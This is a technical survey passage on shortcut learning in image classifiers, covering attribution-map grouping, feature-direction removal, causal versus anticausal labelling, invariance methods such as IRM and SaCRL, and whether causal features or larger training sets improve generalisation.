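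An oracle is a convenient substitute in research but is rarely an option in practice. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who had the data to train one should train the classifier on those data directly. The large gains in the table therefore show what the method can achieve with an excellent teacher. They also depend on the generator, because even a perfect teacher can't reject a shortcut that the altered images never show. When ACE replaced the usual generator, accuracy on Square and Camelyon17 didn't improve at all.

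### Grouping attribution maps

Judging images one by one takes time, and a person may not notice that a few odd attribution maps follow a pattern. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of images.

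The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs according to their contributions. In the simplest case, a unit with a share of 6 and inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the class score.

SpRAy then treats each map as a point in a graph and connects similar maps with strong links. If the maps formed k groups with no links between them, a matrix computed from the graph would have exactly k zero eigenvalues. Real groups overlap, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a clear gap, then inspects the maps in each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates the grouping on handwritten zeros, half red and half white. *Skull-stripping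 induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the analysis to brain scans and averages the maps within each group to make the groups easier to compare.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of 20 object categories. With SpRAy, they found that an older type of classifier, not a neural network, had four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two on a source tag in the corner of upright or wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

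A deep network trained on the same photographs didn't use the tag. But its maps for aeroplanes fell into clearly separate groups, and one group highlighted the border of the picture. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

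The analysis reveals differences between images, so a shortcut that affects all images of a class equally may not form a group of its own. A person also has to decide which groups are a problem. The tag is clearly irrelevant, but hurdles are harder to judge because they do make a horse more likely. Anders and colleagues note that this decision often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the classifier.

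### Removing a direction from the features

Anders and colleagues offer two methods for correcting a network once a person has identified a shortcut. They call these methods class artifact compensation (ClArC). Both can use images with and without the shortcut to find the direction in the network's features that best separates the two groups of images. Let v be that direction, scaled to length 1.

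The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the shortcut to images or features from the other classes and continues training. A source tag that appears with every class no longer predicts "horse". The projective version, P-ClArC, leaves the network's weights unchanged and replaces the features x of each image with

x − (v·x)v + (v·z)v,

where z is the average of the features of images without the shortcut. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), an image has the features (5, 5), and v·z is 2. The image's value along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The correction lowers it by 5, which changes the features to (2, 1). In the direction at right angles to v, the value is 1 both before and after.

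The projection works as intended only if the network stores everything else at right angles to v. If evidence about the lungs lies partly along the direction for a metal token, the correction removes that part too. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* tested P-ClArC with perfect information about which images contained the shortcut. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 78.6% on Square and from 55.3% to 72.1% on Camelyon17. A later variant, RR-ClArC, penalises the output's sensitivity to v and reached 81.3% on Camelyon17, a higher accuracy than counterfactual knowledge distillation achieved.

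In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) try to separate the shortcut from other information before removing it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the features as a larger set of values, most of them close to zero, then reconstructs the originals. The researchers find the 1% of these values that correlate most strongly with the shortcut and set them to zero before the reconstruction. The person only has to say whether each of a small number of images contains the shortcut.

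With 25 labelled images per group, this raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% on skin lesions with coloured bandages, and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on skin lesions still reached 74.3% when all the labelled images were benign. With AlexNet, an older CNN, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 20.2% to 41.2%. Success therefore depends on how cleanly the autoencoder can separate the shortcut from the rest.

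### Judgements of similarity

People can also supply knowledge that isn't about any particular shortcut. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies this task to neural networks by finding the two images with the most similar features and counting the third as the network's choice. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

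The post describes work at Google DeepMind that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, set out in detail. Existing human judgements covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large model without damaging what it had learned. They therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%.
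2. They used the teacher to generate millions of odd-one-out judgements for ImageNet photographs.
3. They trained other models, mostly vision transformers, to match the teacher's probabilities for each choice.

The original models matched the majority human choice on 36–57% of new triplets from widely different categories, and the retrained models on 66–69%. Retraining also changed the features to fit human categories. In one original model's feature space, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, they were closer to other animals.

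The retrained models were also better at some standard tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the models' features using one labelled image per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose when the training and test images showed different subtypes of the same category, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify.

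These results are evidence that human-like features are useful, but not that they are causal. People's choices between a fox, a starfish and a cat show which objects they consider alike, but not which property of an image would change the correct label. Judgements about everyday objects also don't show whether a metal token matters for pneumonia. The retraining happens before the model learns a particular task, so a classifier later fitted to its features can still learn a shortcut if the features record it. None of these tests involved planting or reversing a shortcut.

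### Effort and oversight

All of these methods take up experts' time. For the CelebA portraits, Bender and colleagues generated 500 altered images per round, with up to five rounds in most cases and twelve for the strongest correlation. A human teacher might therefore have to judge 2,500 to 6,000 images. Grouping similar alterations, as SpRAy groups maps, can save time by letting the teacher reject a whole group at once.

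In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five engineers, who valued attribution maps but found searching them for faults exhausting. They then built a tool that collects images in which the map overlaps irrelevant objects and suggests a better region for the user to confirm. Twelve engineers used the tool over two days to correct a gender classifier, and all of them obtained a more accurate classifier than existing techniques produced.

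Better tools don't help when marking a region can't identify the shortcut. A shift in brightness or colour affects every pixel, so an attribution map highlights the whole image, and a mask that covered the shortcut would also cover the evidence. Even a shortcut with a fixed location can be ambiguous. If the map highlights a faint copyright tag, the classifier may be responding to the tag's presence or to its faintness. P-ClArC did not improve the classifier in the CelebA tests with such shortcuts. Altered images can reveal changes in size or colour that maps miss, but Bender and colleagues found that the changes were sometimes hard to identify even in these images.

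Correcting one shortcut can also reveal another. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the use of coloured patches in the skin-lesion images, the attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs. The researchers had not known about this shortcut, so their masks did not cover it.

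## Does the label cause the image, or the image the label?

A person who marks the lungs on an X-ray or rejects an edited picture treats the label as a judgment about the image, so the causal arrow runs from image X to label Y. Much of the causal literature instead treats the label as a fact that existed before the image, such as an infection, which reverses the arrow. Some researchers reject both arrows. The direction matters because it determines which relations should stay the same from one hospital to the next.

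### Labels that exist before the image

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use handwriting as an example. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which produces the image. The label Y therefore causes the image X (Y → X), and a classifier that predicts the digit from the image infers the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Diagnosis has the same form when the label records the illness itself. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of skin cancer labels obtained by biopsy, where the cancer causes the lesion's appearance.

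Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how common the cause is. Pneumonia, for example, would cloud the lungs in the same way whether it was rare or widespread. P(X | Y) then stays the same across hospitals, but a classifier needs P(Y | X), which Bayes' rule gives as

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X).

This changes whenever the illness becomes more or less common.

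The assumption also predicts when unlabelled images are useful. Suppose cancerous and harmless lesions form two clusters of images. Unlabelled images show where the clusters are, and a few biopsies are enough to label them. If the image causes the label, however, the distribution of images carries no information about how images determine labels, so unlabelled images shouldn't help. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) stresses that such results depend on the mechanism being independent of the cause.

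### Labels that come from looking

The imagined students at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper take the opposite view of digit recognition. In their view, the graph is X → Y because an annotator looks at a picture and names the digit. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* describes both views and notes that, under this one, P(Y | X) should be stable across settings because it describes how people name pictures.

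Either graph can be right, depending on the kind of label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* proposes asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, but it could change a dermatologist's judgement that the mole looks "suspicious". Similarly, editing a brain scan could change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to assign to either graph, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

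*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses such edits to formally define the visual cause of a behaviour T, such as a person answering "yes". Two images belong to the same causal class if replacing the current image with either one, and changing nothing else, gives T the same probability. The visual cause of T is the property that distinguishes these classes.

In the main example, two hidden coin flips determine what a picture contains. The first decides whether there is a vertical bar and also affects T directly. The second decides whether there is a horizontal bar and affects T only through the picture. The table gives the observed probability of T.

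| | Horizontal bar | No horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 100% | 33% |
| No vertical bar | 67% | 0% |

T occurs with 67% of the pictures that have a vertical bar and 33% of those that don't. But adding a vertical bar to a picture has no effect on T, because it doesn't change the coin flip. Adding a horizontal bar raises the probability of T from 17% to 83%, so the horizontal bar is the visual cause.

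These pictures fall into four classes when grouped by observed probability and two when grouped by causal effect. Each causal class is made up of two observed classes. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, in almost all models of this kind, causal classes are made up of whole observed classes, so one experiment per observed class is enough to find the visual cause.

They consider MNIST and any other standard vision dataset to be causal data already, because annotators assigned the labels in an experimental setting. Schölkopf and colleagues had used handwritten digits to illustrate the opposite direction, in which the label causes the image.

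Under this definition, which features count as causal depends on the behaviour in question. Moving the needle of a barometer doesn't change the weather, but it may lead someone who sees it to pack an umbrella. The definition also assumes that T comes after the image. If the label is the illness itself, which comes before the X-ray, then no feature of the X-ray is causal, not even cloudy lungs.

### Hidden properties that cause both

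Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, reject both arrows. They imagine a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it. Distracting the photographer may spoil the label but doesn't change the image. Breaking part of the camera's sensor changes the image but not the label. Both must therefore depend on the scene:

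Y ← S → X ← V

S stands for properties that determine the label, such as an object's shape, and V for other properties, such as the background. The two are often correlated, since desks tend to stand in offices and beds in bedrooms, but moving a desk into a bedroom doesn't change its label. Liu and colleagues assume that P(X | S, V) and P(Y | S) are the same everywhere, and that only the joint distribution of S and V changes.

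Under these assumptions, the best interpretation of an image can still vary between settings. A scrawl that could be a 3 or a 5 is more likely to be whichever digit is more common in that setting. The method therefore learns a model of how S and V produce images and labels. One version then makes predictions as if S and V were independent, which removes the association between desks and offices.

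The broken-sensor argument works because the photographer saw the scene. An annotator who sees only the damaged photograph might well label it differently, in which case the image would be a cause of the label.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* also favours a hidden common cause. It treats Y → X as the special case in which labels record the hidden properties almost without error, and X → Y as the special case in which images do. It objects to X → Y partly because learned classifiers are unstable across settings and easy to fool. But these failures are evidence about the networks, and the rule the annotators follow could still be stable.

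The benefit of training on unlabelled images doesn't show whether the label causes the image either. People cite it as evidence for Y → X, but hidden properties that sort images into clusters would produce the same benefit. *Causality matters in medical imaging* adds that even when the image causes the label, unlabelled images may improve an imperfect model by making its estimates less variable.

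### Each graph needs its own condition

Methods that compare environments have to specify what should stay the same. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) derives the condition that the features Φ(X) of an image X must meet if the image's spurious properties don't affect them. E is the environment, ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

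- **Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y**, if the label causes the image. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the features have the same distribution at every hospital.
- **Y ⊥ E | Φ(X)**, if the relevant part of the image causes the label. Images with the same features have the same label frequencies at every hospital. IRM enforces a weaker version of this condition.
- **Φ(X) ⊥ E**, if the relevant part of the input causes the label, but a hidden factor that varies between environments also affects the label directly. The features have the same overall distribution everywhere.

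Wang and Veitch illustrate the last case with product reviews. Cheerful people may write more upbeat reviews and also be quicker to call a review helpful, and the strength of this link may differ between books and electronics. In the photographer's graph, which has a different structure, P(Y | S) is fixed, so Y ⊥ E | Φ(X) is the appropriate condition if the image reveals S exactly. If the image is ambiguous, none of the three conditions is guaranteed.

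A hypothetical example shows how the conditions conflict. In the first version, 30% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B have pneumonia, and the label is a diagnosis made by laboratory test. The lungs look cloudy in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. In the second version, radiologists assign the label by looking at the image, and at both hospitals they label 80% of cloudy images and 5% of clear ones as pneumonia.

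| | Test result, A | Test result, B | Verdict, A | Verdict, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, among images labelled pneumonia | 90% | 90% | 89% | 68% |
| Labelled pneumonia, among cloudy images | 79% | 16% | 80% | 80% |
| Cloudy, among all images | 34% | 12% | 34% | 12% |

Cloudiness is the right evidence in both versions. It satisfies only Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y when the labels are test results, and only Y ⊥ E | Φ(X) when they are verdicts. In each version, a method that strictly enforced either of the other conditions would have to discard it.

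Wang and Veitch demonstrated the problem with two yes-or-no inputs that stand for shape and colour. Shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in both training and test data. Colour agreed 80–95% of the time in the four training environments and 10% of the time at test. In the first experiment, they generated the label first and varied its frequency between training environments. When colour and shape conflicted, IRM's classifier followed colour in one of the two possible cases, which works out at 42.5% accuracy on the test data. When they weighted the examples to make the label frequencies equal across environments, the classifier followed shape in both cases and reached 75%.

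In the second experiment, shape caused the label. Plain IRM now reached 75%, while the weighted version gave every input a score of zero. Developers routinely rebalance labels, but doing so here amounted to assuming a particular causal graph.

### Letting the data choose the condition

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid choosing a graph in advance. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far the features violate each of the three conditions, giving V₁, V₂ and V₃. Each condition then receives the weight

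αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ).

Training lowers the prediction loss together with a penalty that depends mostly on the conditions with the largest weights. Suppose three conditions have violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. With β = 1, their weights are nearly equal, at 36%, 33% and 30%. With β = 50, the first condition has 98% of the weight. β rises during training, and at the end the method selects the condition with the smallest violation. The idea is that useful features can satisfy the right condition but not the wrong ones.

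On artificial data from the three graphs, SaCRL identified the correct graph in at least 95% of runs when it had 5,000 examples from three environments. The results on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. The table compares test accuracy in three sets of experiments. All of them use the original dataset's colour correlations, which reverse in the test data.

| | Arjovsky and colleagues | *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* | Behnam and Wang |
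|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1% | 10.5% | 27.2% |
| IRM | 66.9% | 62.8% | 21.3% |
| CIRCE, which enforces Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | – | – | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | – | – | 45.2% |
| Runs | 10 | 10 | 5 |

SaCRL was 18 points more accurate than ordinary training, but when the colours reversed, its classifier was still less accurate than guessing between the two classes, which would give 50%.

Behnam and Wang say IRM scores low because it enforces the wrong condition. They classify Colored MNIST as anticausal because the label determines the colour. But in the original dataset, the label comes from the digit's shape, and the colour is added afterwards. Wang and Veitch note that, in their simplified version, both graphs fit the data when the labels are balanced in every environment.

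The environments in Colored MNIST differ only in how colour relates to the label, so shape satisfies all three conditions. IRM can therefore use shape without violating its condition. CIRCE enforced the condition that Behnam and Wang consider correct, and it performed worst. The gap between IRM and ordinary training is also small compared with the standard deviations across runs, which were 13.2 and 11.3 points.

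The training set-up may explain more. Behnam and Wang used 5,000 images per environment and a small CNN, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues used a fully connected network. In the other two experiments, 25% of the labels were flipped, but Behnam and Wang's description of the task doesn't mention this. Without flipped labels, shape would determine every label and the best possible accuracy would be close to 100% instead of 75%, so 45.2% would be a worse result. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight from values between 0.5 and 5, using accuracy in the test environment. If they used the same range for IRM and did flip the labels, the penalty may have been too weak, since in the earlier calculation for Colored MNIST it favoured shape only above a weight of about 19.

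Colored MNIST also has only two training environments. In one of Behnam and Wang's tests on artificial data, SaCRL chose the right graph in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89% with three.

The choice is harder to interpret for ordinary pictures. PACS is a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. SaCRL selected Y ⊥ E | Φ(X) when photographs or cartoons were left out of training, and Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y when paintings or sketches were left out. The selection changed even though leaving out one style doesn't change how the remaining pictures got their labels. Statistical tests also rejected all three conditions in every case, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected graph as only the closest of the three.

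### When the labeller is wrong

Even with the correct graph, a classifier may not predict the intended variable. The presence of a dog and a labeller's belief that there is one have different places in the graph, since only the dog can cause barking. In human-labelled data, however, the two differ only where the labeller is mistaken. In those cases, ordinary training favours predicting the labeller's answer, because that answer is the label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* makes the related point that a network trained on radiologists' tumour outlines learns to reproduce the way they draw, not the true anatomy.

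Interventions can separate the two variables only if some of them mislead the labeller and the data also include the truth. A realistic toy dog would meet both conditions if someone who had handled it supplied the label. An edited image that a teacher judges correctly would not, because the teacher's answer would still match the truth.

One could also look for independence relations that hold between real objects but not between people's beliefs about them. But human concepts are coarse, so even the relations people expect between real objects may hold only approximately.

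Mislabelled images may also be scarce. If radiologists misread 5% of X-rays and a hospital checks 200 at random with a more reliable test, only about ten can be used to distinguish a classifier that detects the illness from one that predicts the radiologist's verdict.

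## Do causal features generalise better than all features?

Even when researchers agree on what the label means and know which image properties determine it, they still have to decide whether a classifier should use only those properties or anything that improves its predictions. The argument for using only the causal properties relies on a proof about worst cases. Sceptics reply that real environments are rarely close to the worst case, and that ordinary training on varied data has done about as well as the specialised methods.

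### Large and mild shifts

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the theoretical guarantee before testing it. Let Q stand for any distribution that someone could produce by intervening on the features, however drastically. The predictor f that uses the direct causes of Y is the solution to

minimise over f the maximum over Q of the average loss(Y, f(X)).

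The guarantee assumes that the features include every direct cause of Y, that the mechanism producing Y never changes, and that the new environment differs from the old ones only through interventions on the features.

A version of the earlier three-variable example shows what this safety costs. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

X₁ ← noise with variance 1

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance 1

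X₂ ← Y + noise with variance c

The causal predictor is X₁ alone, and its average squared error is 1 in every environment. In training, c is 1, so the best predictor from both variables is ½X₁ + ½X₂. Its error is half the noise in Y minus half the noise in X₂, so its average squared error is (1 + c)/4.

| Test environment | X₁ only | X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, as in training | 1 | 0.5 |
| c = 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
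| c = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 10 | 1 | 2.75 |
| X₂ set to 10 in every case | 1 | 26.25 |

The causal predictor does better only when the noise in X₂ has more than tripled. As the noise increases further, the error of the predictor that uses X₂ grows without limit. For a collapsed lung, a chest tube corresponds to X₂. If a new hospital inserts tubes slightly less consistently, a classifier that uses them may still be better overall, but not for untreated patients. In simulations of this kind, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features did best only after a strong shift.

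### DomainBed

The best-known comparison for images is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021). Its test suite, DomainBed, combines seven existing datasets, each divided into environments, or "domains", such as the four picture styles in PACS. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, test on the remaining one, and tune every method with the same kind of search over settings. Under this procedure, no specialised method, including IRM, systematically beat well-tuned ordinary training.

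*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites this result as the motivation for a similar check on methods that combine several types of data. Researchers still report improvements on DomainBed with newer methods. For example, Behnam and Wang report state-of-the-art accuracy on three DomainBed datasets, including PACS, for SaCRL, their method for choosing among causal graphs.

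DomainBed is a limited test of causal features, because most of its datasets don't contain a spurious correlation that reverses between training and testing. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, they test whether a classifier can handle a new domain, without building in an explicit spurious correlation. A sketch of a dog lacks the colours of a photograph, but it has no cue that would mislead a classifier into answering "horse". The small number of domains is another limitation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a method that beats ordinary training on average, but notes that datasets with four or six domains are too small to compare worst cases meaningfully.

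Pretraining further complicates the comparison. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) starts, as is common, from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the held-out domain is photographs, such a network has already learned from more than a million photographs.

When researchers controlled the strength of a shortcut, the results were closer to the theory. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data. Specialised methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme and reversed at test, a setting in which ordinary training did worse than chance. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than ordinary training did on data without the added correlation.

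### Sixteen tables

Nastl and Hardt compared sets of features instead of training methods, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables, not images. Each column was a meaningful variable, such as age or education, so they could consult existing research on whether it affects the outcome.

A diabetes task had 25 features and used racial groups as domains. The conservative "causal" set contained four features, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added ones such as obesity and diet, which may be both causes and consequences of diabetes. Six others, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of the disease.

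In all 16 tasks, the best predictors that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, in familiar domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more in new domains. The arguably causal set did better than the conservative one, and adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and similar methods, which typically performed no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features.

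Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, and that advocates of causal methods now need to produce real datasets where these methods succeed. The assumption that the causal features include every cause of the outcome clearly fails in some of the tasks. For predicting deaths in hospital, the conservative set had five of 7,491 features. These can't include everything that determines whether a patient dies, so the experiment compares all features with an incomplete list of causes.

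The result also carries over poorly to images. In the tabular datasets, the known causes leave much of the outcome unexplained, so almost any related feature can help. In a clear photograph of a bird, the bird nearly determines the label, and the background adds little. For diagnosis, "causal" also means different things in the two settings. If the label is the illness itself, cloudy lungs are an effect of it, and Nastl and Hardt's conservative selection would exclude them. Reading an X-ray means looking for such effects, so their finding that effects of the outcome are useful is unsurprising here.

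The closest comparison in photographs favours causal features. When Beery and colleagues cropped wildlife pictures to the animal, the error fell at both familiar and new camera sites. But cropping also enlarges the animal, so the gain may not come from removing the background.

### Shifts in a hidden cause

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute results like those of Nastl and Hardt to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. In data on who receives food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and access to food stamps. The data don't record the policy, so the relation between income and receiving food stamps can differ between states even if income is a cause.

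Such a confounder can reverse an apparent effect. Suppose it has two states. In one, X is around 1 and Y = X + 10. In the other, X is around 11 and Y = X − 10. Y rises with X in both states, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down, from about 11 to about 1. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, Group DRO and ordinary regression all got the direction wrong. Regression got it right when it also included summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X. Adding another variable influenced by the confounder helped further, which would explain why non-causal features can be useful in new places.

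Their theory divides up the information that a prediction carries about the label. It equals:

- the information that the features carry about the label within each environment,
- minus half the variation (how much the features differ between environments among examples with the same label),
- plus half the label shift (how much the label frequencies differ),
- plus half the feature shift (how much the features differ overall),
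- minus half the concept shift (how much the environment still reveals about the label once the features are known),
- minus the information in the features that the prediction fails to use.

Reddy and colleagues then argue that the four middle terms cancel when a hidden confounder affects both the features and the label, provided the features are all causes or all effects of the label. A learner should therefore maximise the information the features carry about the label within each environment, instead of looking for one relation that holds across all environments.

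The full decomposition is sound, but the cancellation doesn't hold in general. Suppose 90% of people in one environment and 10% in another have a hidden trait, and a feature and the outcome both almost always match it. If the environments are equally large, the feature carries nearly 1 bit of information about the outcome in the pooled data but only about 0.47 bits within each environment. The shortened formula leaves out this difference. The paper's measurements are also doubtful. For seven of eight datasets, the estimated concept shift is between 1.88 and 2.13, although the information about a yes-or-no label can't exceed 1 bit.

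The measured accuracies don't depend on this argument. The table gives averages over the eight datasets. XGBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees.

| | Familiar domains, all features | New domains, causal | New domains, arguably causal | New domains, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
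| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

IRM lost less accuracy than the plain network on moving to new domains, but only because it started so much lower. The figures average over five random choices of settings, which puts IRM at a disadvantage because it is so sensitive to its penalty weight. In a separate comparison, from the slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, the plain network scored 83.7% in familiar domains and 80.9% in new ones, while IRM scored 67.7% and 65.5%. The table also qualifies Nastl and Hardt's result, since the arguably causal features did slightly better in new domains than the full set for the plain network and Group DRO.

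These datasets are again tabular, but one experiment with images tests a related idea. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave classifiers information about the domain, using descriptions such as "a pencil sketch". On PACS, this improved on ordinary pooled training in most cases, though only marginally for the largest pretrained models.

### Noisy labels and averages over environments

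Two other explanations concern the training data. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that wrong labels push ordinary training towards shortcuts. With 1,000 correctly labelled examples and a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, a classifier based on the stable feature has no exceptions to memorise, and one based on the shortcut has 100. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random raises these numbers to 250 and 300, which halves the stable feature's advantage.

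In general, for n examples, a shortcut that agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of cases and a fraction η of flipped labels, the shortcut classifier has to memorise

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

more examples than the stable one. Memorising an example requires additional weight, and gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut classifier has the smaller weights if the stable feature itself needs enough extra weight to outweigh this memorisation cost.

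Qiao and Low also show that IRM and Group DRO resist label noise. This helped on artificial data, but the specialised methods had no clear advantage on real benchmarks with added noise. They suggest that shortcuts may do less damage in practice than the theory implies. Their account fits the fact that ordinary training fails badly on Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, but not on most of DomainBed.

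*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) attributes the success of ordinary training to large differences between the training environments. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed at test, ordinary training reached 28.3% accuracy when colour had agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 49.5% when it had agreed 90% and 50% of the time. The paper's network for greyscale images reached 64.5%.

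The average agreement between colour and label may matter more here than the difference between environments. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images in the first case and 70% in the second, while shape agrees in 75%. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore follows colour in the first case and shape in the second. Shape would be just as advantageous in ordinary training if colour agreed with the label in 70% of the images in each of two environments, with no difference between them. Zheng and Teng's theorems can't be used to settle this because they require more than three environments, and their experiments used only artificial data.

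*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a result that fits this reading, from a version of Colored MNIST with a third training environment. Accuracy on the hardest domain remained far below the median when colour still mostly indicated the correct label in the new environment, but the gap nearly closed when colour mostly indicated the wrong one. If the environments are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled images in the first case and about 63% in the second, compared with 75% for shape in both. IRM needs environment labels to detect that colour is unreliable, but ordinary training can learn this from pooled data that contain enough exceptions.

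### Does scale remove shortcuts?

If ordinary training needs exceptions, a large enough collection of images might supply them. The test case is CLIP, a vision-language model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Without further training, it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP did far better on sketches and paintings than earlier networks trained on photographs.

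Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked whether CLIP had learned to generalise or had just been trained on sketches and paintings. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural pictures, "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, or ambiguous. They used classifiers based on these labels to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from a collection of 200 million. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size and removed misplaced images from the test sets.

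| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, models trained without renditions were about 40% as accurate as models trained on an equally large random sample, and this ratio stayed much the same from 4 million to 57 million images. Natural images helped a little, since models that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Broad data solve the problem for a developer whose users will upload drawings. They offer less protection against conditions that the data don't cover, and a change of style is also different from a reversed shortcut.

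*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) directly tested 194 public models of this type for shortcuts. It used CelebA's blond-hair task and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can suggest the wrong type of car. For example, a pickup truck might appear on a city street beside a traffic light. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that larger models, or larger training sets, always ranked higher. The last row comes from comparisons in which only the size of the image network varied.

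| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average effect of a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

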